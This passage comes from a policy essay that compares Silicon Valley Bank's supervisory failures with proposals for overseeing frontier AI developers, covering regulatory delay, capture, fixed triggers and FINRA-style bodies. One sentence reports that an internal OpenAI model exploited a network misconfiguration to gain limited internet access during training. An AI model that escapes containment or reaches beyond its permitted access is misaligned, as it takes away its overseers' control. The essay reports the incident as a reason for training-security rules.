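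This is evidence against job-seeking as the general explanation, though a study of job moves cannot rule out favors by individual supervisors. The study also provides little evidence about another kind of capture, in which supervisors who talk to bankers every day come to think like them. The Inspector General thought SVB's supervisors had shared the managers' belief that the bank's depositors were loyal. The supervisors may have picked up that belief from the managers, or they may have made the same mistake independently.

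### Does supervision work?

Researchers have to look beyond failed banks to judge whether supervision works. Simple comparisons can mislead them because supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, which can make close supervision look harmful even when it helps.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matches and compares banks of similar size that receive different amounts of supervision. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, so a bank may be among the top five in one district while a bank of the same size ranks well down the list in another. According to a 2016 summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, a top-five bank received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five.

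The banks that received more attention made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. A smaller share of their loans was at least 90 days overdue, and that share varied less over time. Liberty Street Economics reported no statistically significant difference in their capital ratios or in the reserves they held against bad loans. The extra attention seems to have made their lending safer without increasing the capital and reserves they held to absorb losses.

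Another study, by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, uses an accidental loss of staff at the federal savings and loan regulator. In the 1980s, the regulator's ninth district, run from Dallas, lost much of its experienced staff and took at least two years to recover. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, lenders in the district grew much faster and took more risk than similar lenders in other districts, which were still examined regularly. They also took more risk than commercial banks in the same region, which helps rule out a local boom as the explanation for the growth.

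Both studies measure how much attention supervisors give banks, and suggest that more attention makes banks safer. SVB was receiving plenty of attention by 2022, but its supervisors were slow to take stronger action. The main measures in the Hirtle study would also have missed much of SVB's problem, because they cover risky lending and SVB's losses were on government-backed bonds. Most researchers in this field work for or with the banking agencies because they need access to confidential ratings.

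Tarullo thinks the wider literature shows that supervision has helped. But he suspects it doesn't help enough to catch dangerous banks that comply with the rules, because three of the 25 largest US banks failed within weeks of each other. That is a small sample, and he acknowledges that First Republic might have survived if the other two had not failed first.

### The same pressures on an AI regulator

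Politics might push an AI regulator toward delay, though this is less clear than in banking. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argues that policy leans toward imposing controls when a technology is new and poorly understood. Lobbyists with more expertise than legislators can then bend those controls in their companies' favor. Such capture could produce rules that look strict but mainly burden smaller competitors. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues worry more that industry influence could weaken goals such as safety and transparency.

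International competition could replace lending as the standard argument for leniency. Bank supervisors hear that strict supervision will reduce lending, and AI supervisors would probably hear that it will cause the country to lose its lead over foreign rivals. The federal government has already moved toward leniency. The Trump administration rescinded a 2023 executive order on AI standards in January 2025 and adopted a "light touch" approach that puts innovation first (Koonin, 2026). An official would find the argument about rivals hard to answer, because nobody can easily measure how far a month's delay sets a country back.

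The pay gap between regulators and industry would probably be wider in AI than in banking, where Tarullo already doubts that the average large-bank examiner can spot hidden risks. Wills thinks agencies can attract good people by offering public service and decision-making power. The forum post *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages. Member companies would each have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors, and would lend it safety staff. The post concedes that industry might capture such a body, but argues that tech companies already have enormous influence through private lobbying. Higher pay would make hiring easier, but the body would depend on the companies it supervises for its money and some of its staff.

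An AI regulator would also depend on developers to explain their own technology. In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Bennett argues for what he calls dedicated continuous supervision, in which a permanent team follows each company all year. He accepts that supervisors could never read everything and would have to rely partly on what the company selects for them. He also points out that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to the risk measures in banking, which he sees as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. The lack of such a measure would also make delay more likely. SVB's examiners waited to act, and an examiner who had to prove that an AI model is dangerous would have less evidence to show her superiors than they had.

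Bennett thinks close supervision is affordable in AI because only three to six US companies work at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. But these few AI companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, so an examiner has few other places to look for a job or a second opinion. Senior officials will also listen if one of these companies complains.

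### A regulator the president can dismiss

For most of the last century, Congress could create agencies whose heads the president could not fire over policy. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners in 2025 because he considered their service inconsistent with his priorities, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

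On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in her post while she challenges her dismissal in court. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on a tradition of protecting central banks from political interference (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve may therefore keep its independence, but he sees nothing in the *Slaughter* opinion that would spare the OCC or the FDIC. He expects more leniency as a result. Elected politicians have shorter time horizons than officials with secure jobs, so they care more about growth now than about a crisis later.

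The Supreme Court majority disputed that independence produces neutral expertise, quoting an earlier opinion that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. The 2006 fight over property lending gives this some support, since Congress was pressing nominally independent agencies to be lenient. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had designed such agencies to base their decisions on nonpartisan expertise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

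Silicon Valley Bank's record weakens the case that independence keeps regulators from delaying. The bank's federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the agency with the strongest claim to independence, and it still delayed for years. Independence might reduce one kind of pressure, but it doesn't address supervisors' reliance on checklists or the risk to their careers when they push for action.

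The ruling would matter directly for AI. The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that any new federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block a model's release, and the Treasury's proposed industry body, which would report to a Treasury official. He prefers an independent standards board with outside auditors, modeled on accounting. The Court limited its ruling to the FTC, so Gadinis goes slightly further than the decision, but the Court's reasoning supports his conclusion.

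A president who was alarmed about AI could use control over a regulator to make it act quickly, and voters would know whom to blame if it did not. But its strictness could then change with each election, or a president could use the regulator against companies he dislikes.

The FTC offers an early hint of how closely an agency may follow the White House. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that within days of the ruling, the FTC issued an AI policy statement that closely tracked the administration's agenda. The ruling may have changed little, though, because the president had removed the commission's Democrats more than a year earlier. State regulators don't answer to the president, but the FTC also asserted in its statement that federal law could override some state AI laws.

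### Remedies

Wills thinks careful design can manage these problems. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his post, he recommends supervision only where the goal is important enough to justify giving officials discretion and no other kind of regulation can achieve it. Bennett argues that most objections to supervision apply to all regulation, since companies can hide things from any regulator. He makes an exception for capture, which he thinks supervision tends to worsen because supervisors have so much latitude and work largely in secret.

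Bennett repeats a list of safeguards from Wills's article. An agency could:

- move supervisors to a different company at least every five years
- make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised
- examine the same issue at several companies at once
- give overlapping agencies responsibility for the same company
- have outsiders review supervisors' work, or appoint someone to argue against the team's view

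Most of these measures are meant to stop supervisors from growing too close to a company. They do less to reduce pressure from an agency's own leaders, and some could make delay worse.

Rotating examiners brings in people with no past judgments to defend, but at SVB the new team still hesitated to contradict the old team's recent ratings. Shorter postings also make it more likely that a failure will happen after an examiner has left, and the examiner in the example gains from pushing only if she stays long enough. A waiting period before taking an industry job would remove one temptation, but it might also deter AI researchers from joining the government.

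Second reviews have a mixed record. At SVB, reviews by officials in Washington and California slowed both the rating downgrades and the enforcement agreement. Reviewers who can only approve or block a case increase the evidence a team needs before it can act. They would probably help more if they also asked why a team has not acted.

Tarullo suggests a formal process for requests to escalate, with named officials who must decide by a deadline. This would not change anyone's career incentives, but it would leave a record of who refused. He is skeptical of paying examiners bonuses based on the market price of a bank's shares and debt. Prices cannot reflect problems that the bank has hidden, and a bank may fail long after the responsible examiner has moved on.

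He has more hope for a method the Federal Reserve uses for the eight largest US banking groups. Supervisors and economists meet in overlapping committees where they can raise a worry informally, before it becomes a case that someone might reject. Extending this to thousands of other banks would take far more skilled staff than the agencies have, and some participants told him the program had grown rigid. An AI regulator overseeing a handful of companies could staff a similar program.

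Tarullo thinks the most promising reform may be for supervisors to use AI themselves, though he admits this is speculative. A model would search confidential and public data for signs of trouble at each bank, and supervisors would have to investigate every warning and report what they did about it or why they did nothing. Examiners could then raise unpopular concerns without having to come up with them themselves. The required reports matter as much as the model, because SVB's supervisors did not change their plans when an existing statistical program flagged the bank's parent company. An AI regulator would have a further difficulty, since it might have to rent the model from a company it supervises.

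## Fixed rules and supervisory judgment in banking

If officials tend to delay acting on risks they see, one answer is to set the response in advance. Congress tried this after the savings and loan crisis by creating prompt corrective action, a system that sorts banks into categories by how much capital they hold. When a bank drops into a lower category, its supervisor must take certain steps and may take others. A trigger is a measurable condition that obliges a regulator or a firm to take a step set in advance.

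Prompt corrective action never applied to SVB, because the bank's reported capital stayed well above the minimum.

### Why bank rules use stand-ins

Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing, so the rules set requirements for things that officials can count, chiefly capital and liquidity. Capital rules give each kind of asset a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how much the asset might lose. If the requirement is 8%, a bank needs $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary business loans weighted at 100%, but only $4 million for $100 million of sound home mortgages weighted at 50%.

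Regulators base risk weights mostly on how each kind of asset performed in the past. This gives banks a reason to look for assets that are riskier than their weights imply, since those usually pay more for the same amount of capital.

Credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer up to a set amount on request, are a classic example of banks adjusting to a fixed rule. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the first international capital rules, and the US agencies adopted them. Under these rules, a bank needed no capital for a line of up to one year but had to count a longer line at half its value. With an 8% requirement, a $100 million line required $4 million of capital if it lasted 13 months and none if it lasted 364 days. Tarullo recounts that banks responded by writing a high percentage of their lines for just under a year. The public could not see this, but Marc Saidenberg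 and Til Schuermann, two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noticed it and wrote about it.

No bank had broken the rule, but it no longer worked as intended. Regulators had presumably chosen the zero charge by looking at lines of every length up to a year. Customers are more likely to draw on longer lines, so once most lines ran for 364 days, the zero charge covered riskier promises than regulators had studied. A pattern measured before a policy may not hold once people respond to the policy, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

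After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed a charge on every committed line of credit. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more "uncommitted" lines while informally assuring customers that they will honor them. Banks don't formally report uncommitted lines to regulators, so only someone with access to the bank is likely to spot the practice.

A cruder rule is harder to get around. The leverage ratio requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of risk, so a bank can't reduce its requirement by choosing assets with low risk weights. But it requires as much capital for a short-term Treasury bill as for an unsecured loan to a start-up, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to sell the bill and keep the loan. Most regulators therefore use the ratio only as a backup.

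### What a rule can check and a supervisor can see

In 2016, the economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend drew a distinction that helps show which jobs suit rules and which suit supervisors. As Tarullo reports it, regulation needs verifiable information, while supervision needs only observable information. Information is verifiable if a third party, such as a court, could confirm it. It is observable if a supervisor can see it for herself, even if she might not be able to prove it to anyone else.

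The amount of a bank's capital is verifiable, but whether its managers understand their own risk model is usually only observable. An examiner might conclude after an hour of vague answers that they don't. A system with only rules couldn't use that conclusion, because nobody could write a rule requiring managers to give convincing answers. The drawback of letting the examiner act on it is that she has little evidence to show her superiors, or a judge, if the bank disagrees.

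By this test, SVB looks like a case suited to fixed rules. Outsiders could check its growth, its share of uninsured deposits and its unrealized losses, and bank analysts knew about the losses. Supervisors could find the danger without judging anyone's character, but they needed a rule that used the right numbers or a reason to act on the numbers they had.

### Three triggers tested on SVB

At the end of 2022, SVB reported about $15 billion of equity, the owners' stake. Tarullo notes that if the bank had valued its bonds at market prices, its equity would have been about minus $3 billion, meaning that it owed more than its assets were worth.

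The table applies three possible triggers to SVB. Only the reported-capital trigger resembles one in US law at the time. The thresholds for the other two are illustrative, and the dates and counts are estimates.

| Trigger | Would it have fired at SVB? | When? | Other banks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capital falls below the regulatory minimum | No | Never | Almost none |
| Unrealized losses exceed half of capital | Yes | In the figures for June 2022 | More than 700 |
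| Assets double in two years, and the share of uninsured deposits is in the top 5% for banks of similar size | Yes | By mid-2021 | Fewer than 8, probably including Signature |

SVB recorded most of its bonds at their original cost until it sold them. For the rest, a rule open to all but the largest banks let it exclude price falls from its regulatory capital. Its reported capital therefore stayed high as its losses grew, and a rule triggered by low capital could not take effect. Even the bond sale that set off the run lost only $1.8 billion, which would have left SVB with roughly $14 billion of reported capital.

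Subtracting unrealized losses from capital would have given a warning about seven months before SVB failed. The bank's unrealized losses were about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and about 110% of its capital by autumn 2022. If they grew steadily, they passed half of its capital around April 2022, which would have first appeared in the June quarterly figures.

A fixed rule based on unrealized losses would have produced many false alarms. Federal Reserve staff found that in September 2022 more than 700 banks, roughly 15% of all US banks, had unrealized losses exceeding half of their capital, and nearly all of them survived. One reason is that a bank with loyal depositors is in better shape than its bond losses suggest. When interest rates rise, it earns more on new loans while paying its depositors only a little more, so its deposits become more valuable. Tarullo, citing the economist Andrew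 Metrick, points out that this gain disappears if the depositors leave. The losses were therefore most dangerous at banks whose depositors were likely to run.

The trigger that combines growth with uninsured deposits comes closer to that. SVB's assets more than doubled between the end of 2019 and its move to the large-bank group in 2021, and its share of uninsured deposits had long been among the highest for banks of its size. Roughly 150 US banks have $10 billion to $250 billion in assets, so the top 5% is seven or eight banks, and the growth condition would have removed some of those. Signature had also more than doubled in size, funded by large uninsured deposits, so it would probably have met both conditions. First Republic probably would not have, because its share of uninsured deposits was significantly lower.

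This trigger does well partly because its conditions were chosen with knowledge of which banks failed. Someone designing it in 2018 might have chosen loan growth or commercial property, which had caused earlier failures. The trigger would also have fired before SVB had lost much on its bonds, so officials would have learned from it that the bank was unusual, but not what to do about it.

When a bank passes a test, officials can also become less alert. In a 2023 report that Tarullo quotes, the Basel Committee warned that rules can miss the risks of unusual business models and provide "false comfort to supervisors and the public". It added that supervisors may lack the standing to challenge a bank until it hits a trigger, which is often too late.

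### The rule that SVB broke

At least one rule exposed a weakness at SVB. From July 2022 the bank fell short of the 30-day liquidity rule, which relied on the bank's own stress test, but its supervisors accepted the shortfall as "operational".

A stricter rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, also requires enough liquid assets for 30 days, but regulators rather than the bank set the assumptions about how fast customers will withdraw. SVB was exempt until December 2022, when its use of short-term funding from financial markets passed a threshold. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review estimated that, under the version of the rule in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The breach would have come late and been fairly small for a bank that lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

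Dan Davies, who used to work on regulatory policy at the Bank of England, thinks the missing ratio would have given supervisors more than a limit. In Back of Mind's *regulation is the scientist, supervision is the monster*, he points out that every ratio comes with a method of calculation and a schedule of reports. Without the ratio, SVB's supervisors had to dig out the information themselves. They also had a harder case to make, because a junior official will struggle to persuade confident executives that their strategy is dangerous, but can much more easily ask them why they cannot meet a number that the law requires.

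SVB's supervisors could have made a version of that easy argument in the summer of 2022 but didn't. This weakens Davies's case but doesn't refute it. The 30-day test was the bank's own, so managers could dispute what a shortfall meant and later change the test's assumptions. A standard ratio would have made both harder, though an official who wanted to avoid a confrontation could still have given the bank more time.

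### Stronger rules or better-aimed supervision

Some people concluded from SVB's failure that the rules were too weak, a view reflected in the title of a 2025 article by Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*. In a June 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that several government reviews had identified the 2019 loosening of large-bank rules as a key contributor to the failure. They also questioned the independence of Starling, the firm behind the second Federal Reserve review, because it appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the 2019 changes.

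Requiring more banks to count falls in bond prices against their regulatory capital has support from both sides. The banking agencies proposed this in July 2023. That proposal was never adopted, but the agencies included a similar change in a March 2026 proposal that was otherwise much friendlier to banks. The change would help less than it seems to, because banks would still not have to deduct losses on bonds classified as held to maturity. SVB kept most of its portfolio in that category, and other banks could move bonds into it, just as they once moved credit lines to 364 days.

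Tarullo rejects raising the requirements so high that supervision would hardly matter, because the rules would have to be strict enough to cover every way of gaming them. He expects that banks would then lend much less, or that lending would move to firms outside the banking rules, where a panic could do more damage. He is open to a moderate increase in capital requirements as insurance against poor supervision.

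In his House testimony, *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, Newell (2023) compared supervision to management consulting and blamed misdirected supervision rather than weak rules. Newell, a lawyer and former Federal Reserve official, was a senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, but said he was speaking for himself. He disputed the Federal Reserve's conclusion that its supervisors had become less assertive. He argued that they were assertive about governance and paperwork, and that their ratings often had no connection to a bank's actual risk.

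He also argued that the habit was old and deliberate. In 2009, drawing on lessons from the financial crisis, the New York Fed had recommended paying less attention to banks' systems and more to the risks themselves. Yet in May 2023, after the failures, one agency told its examiners that assessing a bank's risk management was at least as important as assessing its exposures.

The record supports Newell's account of what supervisors focused on, since only one of the 31 open findings concerned interest rates. His account explains the delay less well, because supervisors were also slow on the subjects he thinks absorbed them. Their enforcement agreement on governance and liquidity never got past a draft, so a better choice of subjects would not have shortened the delay.

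### The narrowing of US supervision since 2025

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, extends Newell's diagnosis in *Modernizing financial regulation*, concluding that "more findings do not equal better supervision". She proposes that supervisors concentrate on material financial risks, meaning those that could threaten a bank's survival.

Bowman gave her best evidence in a speech on November 25, 2026. She said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB between 2019 and March 2023 required the bank to shorten the maturities of its bonds or restructure those it intended to hold to maturity (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*, 2026).

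The changes that followed from this view are now largely in place. The Federal Reserve published new operating principles for its examiners in October 2025 and relaxed its ratings for large banks that November. The joint OCC and FDIC rule defining an unsafe or unsound practice took effect on November 2, 2026, Orrick reports. It applies only to future actions.

The new definition is narrower than the one many courts had used, which came from John Horne, a banking regulator who advised Congress in 1966. He described an unsafe practice as an imprudent one whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule, officials must generally show that material harm is likely, not just possible. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) cites the failures of SVB and other large banks in March 2023 as evidence that supervisors should focus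 on material financial risks.

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. Opponents argued that examiners would find it harder to act early and that weak policies and controls can be an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that the commenters had not shown this link and that it did not match the agencies' experience. They added that examiners can still make nonbinding observations and can go further if a weakness in a bank's procedures is serious enough to meet the new standard.

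SVB is a difficult case for the new standard. Under it, an examiner who objected to the bank's bonds in mid-2021 would have had to show that harm was likely, which meant predicting the sharpest rise in interest rates in decades. The test for issuing a finding is easier to meet, at least as proposed. It required only that a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material harm under foreseeable conditions, or that the bank had broken a banking law. The 30-day liquidity shortfall would have met that test, but it is less clear that the three urgent governance findings of May 2022 would have.

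Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". His main objection is that the rules rely on stand-ins for risk, and examiners often learn by studying how a bank lends and tests its models that it is taking more risk than the rules were meant to allow. He also notes that outsiders cannot tell which processes examiners have stopped checking. If examiners have stopped checking the models that some banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, the public may find out only after the next market shock.

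The November 2022 finding on SVB's interest-rate model shows why process and risk are hard to separate. Examiners criticized a process, and Bowman is right that they should then have demanded that the bank reduce its risk. But they could not have used the bank's own figures to judge how much risk there was without first discovering that the model was wrong.

Tarullo cites a press report that the Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Since April 2026, its examiners have needed specific approval for any exam that covers the same practice at several banks. Examiners conducting one such exam, a liquidity review, were about to recommend an urgent finding at SVB when the bank failed.

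Policy is changing while the evidence is still coming in. Starling's first report, in September 2026, mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). In its second, released on November 30, Starling concluded that supervisors had been very active without dealing with the central interest-rate risk, and that such problems recur under officials with different policy views, according to a Chinese financial news item (CFi.CN, 2026, *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源*). The last of four planned reports is due in early 2027, with outside experts' recommendations to follow. If Starling is right that these problems persist when policy changes, a new policy on which risks matter most will probably not be enough to fix them.

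### Forcing a decision without dictating it

Regulators can combine rules with judgment. A rule can require officials to decide by a certain date, or to explain themselves, and still leave the decision to them. Such rules are meant to reduce the kind of delay seen at SVB, where officials often left matters unsettled rather than refusing to act.

An agency could adopt Tarullo's idea of a deadline for deciding on examiners' requests to escalate, and extend it to any serious problem a bank has left unfixed. SVB's supervisors decided in July 2022 that they needed an enforcement agreement. A 90-day limit would have expired in October 2022, about five months before the bank failed.

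A deadline would have prevented repeated reviews from delaying the agreement. It would still have come late, because SVB's unrealized losses already exceeded its capital by that autumn. A deadline also does nothing about risks that supervisors haven't formally cited. They never issued a finding on SVB's bond losses, so no deadline would have applied to them. Examiners might even issue fewer findings, or accept weak fixes, to avoid triggering a deadline.

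An agency could require officials who decline to escalate to write down their reasons and sign them. At SVB, this would have applied when supervisors dropped the enforcement action in 2021, postponed the lower ratings that autumn, and accepted the "operational" label in 2022. Later reviewers could also tell whether an examiner had raised a concern and a superior had overruled it.

Starling's initial findings strengthen the case. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* summarizes them as blaming a culture of risk aversion and the spreading of decisions among many staff. If one person has to sign, responsibility is harder to spread. The risk-averse culture may survive, though, because a cautious official can write a cautious memo, and staff may learn standard wording that protects them whatever happens.

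Publishing the records might put more pressure on officials, but Tarullo warns that examiners might do more of their work in informal conversations if supervisory information became public. Keeping the records inside the agency avoids this, but then only its leaders and inspector general can act on them, and the leaders may have been the ones who wanted leniency.

A trigger could also require officials to make a decision without telling them which one. For example, if a bank doubled in size within two years and had an extreme share of uninsured deposits, its supervisor would have 60 days either to require a change, such as slower growth, shorter-term bonds or more capital, or to explain in writing why the bank is safe without one. The supervisor would have to decide again every quarter for as long as the bank met both conditions.

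With a trigger that forces a review, no examiner has to raise the alarm and risk a rebuff from her superiors, a problem that deadlines and records don't address. False alarms also do less harm. If the trigger flags seven banks and only two are in danger, an automatic limit on growth would penalize five sound banks for nothing, while a forced review would mean some meetings and paperwork for them. But the trigger has to be fairly selective, because an agency that had to review more than 700 banks every quarter would soon be approving most of them without a proper look.

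Banks would still try to stay just below the threshold, as they did with credit lines. Sometimes that would be harmless. A bank could reduce its share of uninsured deposits by spreading large accounts among several banks so that deposit insurance covered them, which would make a run less likely. Other responses, such as briefly cutting assets just before the reporting date, would hide the risk without reducing it.

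Above all, officials who must put their reasons in writing could still decide wrongly. In 2021 SVB's supervisors would probably have written that its depositors were loyal and its bonds were backed by the government, because they believed it. But those reasons would have been on file in the summer of 2022, when customers were withdrawing money and the bonds were losing value, and someone would have had to sign them again.

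## Fixed rules and supervisory judgment for frontier AI developers

The triggers that might have flagged SVB used numbers that banks already reported, such as asset growth and uninsured deposits. AI regulators have no measure as good. The one they use most is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Most proposals for overseeing developers therefore rely on judgment, though they differ on whether it should come from a government supervisor, an industry body, a private certifier or the company itself.

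### Wills's case for supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach works, the goal justifies giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, partly because suing a company afterwards is a poor remedy for harm to society as a whole, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

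His scheme starts with a statute that would forbid companies from doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they accepted supervision. Companies that accepted would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could follow up by reading internal documents, interviewing staff at any level and sitting in on meetings.

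At first, supervisors would mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's license. The required changes could presumably apply to a model already in use, so supervisors could partly undo a release. They could also stagger releases, giving safety-critical institutions time to prepare before everyone gets a new capability. Wills expects companies to be forthcoming because supervisors would be more lenient with those that are.

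Wills acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Companies would not always know how to comply. Officials might use their powers arbitrarily or too eagerly, and their remit might grow until it distracted them from the most serious risks. An agency that holds several developers' secrets would also attract hackers. He thinks careful design and good hiring can limit these problems.

SVB bears most directly on Wills's condition that supervision can reach its goal. He expects officials to start gently and escalate quickly if the evidence calls for it, which is roughly how bank supervision is meant to work, but SVB's supervisors did not escalate quickly enough. Supervisors who are free to start with an informal warning are also free to stop there. Wills's list of drawbacks includes officials who are too harsh or too deferential, but not officials who see the danger clearly and wait.

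The effect of an official's hesitation depends on whether a company needs approval to release a model. If the company may release it unless an official objects, the model goes out while the official hesitates. If the company must wait for approval, as drugmakers wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hesitation delays the release. Wills describes a power to delay, so his supervisors would have to act to stop a release. An approval requirement would block releases until they acted, but it would also hold back useful models whenever the agency was short of staff, and it would miss a model that a company used only internally. The Trump administration has rejected the idea. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that it would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

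### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

Wills says little about when judgment should give way to rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, proposed starting with principles and moving toward rules. They describe a spectrum from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce, and companies can be surer what they require, but rules go out of date, adapt less well than principles and encourage box-ticking.

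"From Principles to Rules" considers how specific the requirements for nine safety practices should be, including model testing, security controls and misuse monitoring, and who should specify them. It recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how they do it, and urgently build up the regulators' abilities. A few requirements could be rules from the start, and more would follow over time.

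The recommendation depends on explicit assumptions and comes with the caveat that anyone who rejects them may want more rules sooner. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives. It also assumes that regulators know little, that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can live with uncertainty.

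Some of this is out of date, because developers have learned more since 2024 about how to contain a model during training, mostly from their own failures. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. Lorica, a data scientist, is generally wary of new AI regulation, but he calls training security basic hygiene and supports concrete requirements for it. A rule against live internet access in frontier training would be easy to write and fairly easy to check.

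Silicon Valley Bank's examiners often judged its practices correctly but still missed how much risk it had taken, which seems to weaken the assumption that regulators are good at judging a company's practices.

Banking also shows that detailed rules can take decades to follow a broad standard. The agencies have enforced the ban on unsafe or unsound practices since 1966 but did not formally define such practices until 2026, when officials adopted a definition that narrowed the ban. Schuett and colleagues hope that regulators will write detailed rules once they have learned enough, but the rules may come when officials who want lighter oversight are in charge of writing them.

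### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law has to define whom it covers, no matter who does the judging. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that it should cover large developers, not particular models. Their main example of the model-based approach is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, at a cost of more than $100 million.

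That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by "thinking" for longer. Much of its ability came from compute used after the main training run, including while it was answering. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, but it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after its release, all of its use might count as training. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, it is unclear whether the law should cover a smaller model built to that design. Companies could use these ambiguities to stay just under the threshold, much as banks wrote credit lines for 364 days.

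They suggest covering any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, which would mean five to ten firms in the United States. A regulator could look at everything such a company does, including how it guards its algorithms, whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems, and which models it never releases. Ball adds in a separate paper that companies now update their models' weights almost weekly, so a regulator that approved one version would soon be looking at another.

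Bank supervision already works this way, and it did not prevent delay at SVB. Supervisors sorted banks into tiers by total assets, and the $100 billion line kept SVB under lighter supervision while it doubled in size. A spending threshold could fail similarly if a small company found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Officials could cover that gap if they had the power to add companies by name. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what a covered company would have to do, so their proposal could be combined with strict rules, loose rules or Wills's supervisors.

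### Private certifiers and a FINRA for AI

Some proposals give supervisory judgment to private bodies because the government lacks expertise. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorize several competing private bodies, which developers could choose to join. Each body would check that its members meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, courts could not hold those developers liable under tort law when customers misuse their models.

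The reward gives companies a reason to join voluntarily. But it covers harm done by customers, so it gives companies less reason to guard against a model that escapes control inside the company. Competition among certifiers might produce better tests or more lenient ones. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and wants the government to keep overseeing the certifiers.

A more popular model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers, who have to join it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI. Under Google's version, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

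*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed design for a FINRA-style body. Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the government could add companies that structured themselves to avoid that threshold. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 independent and 10 industry members. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body and let it pay engineers roughly $1 million a year each. Its staff would examine developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests before deployment.

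Thomas's proposal puts pressure on the body to act, which most other proposals do not. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. The law would require the body to enforce its rules, and the agency could punish it if it did not. Thomas also expects members to want their rivals scrutinized. If he is right, members would complain when oversight of their rivals was too lenient, whereas bank supervisors hear mainly from banks that find them too strict. But rivals would not complain about a weakness that suited all of them, such as a standard test that every company's models pass.

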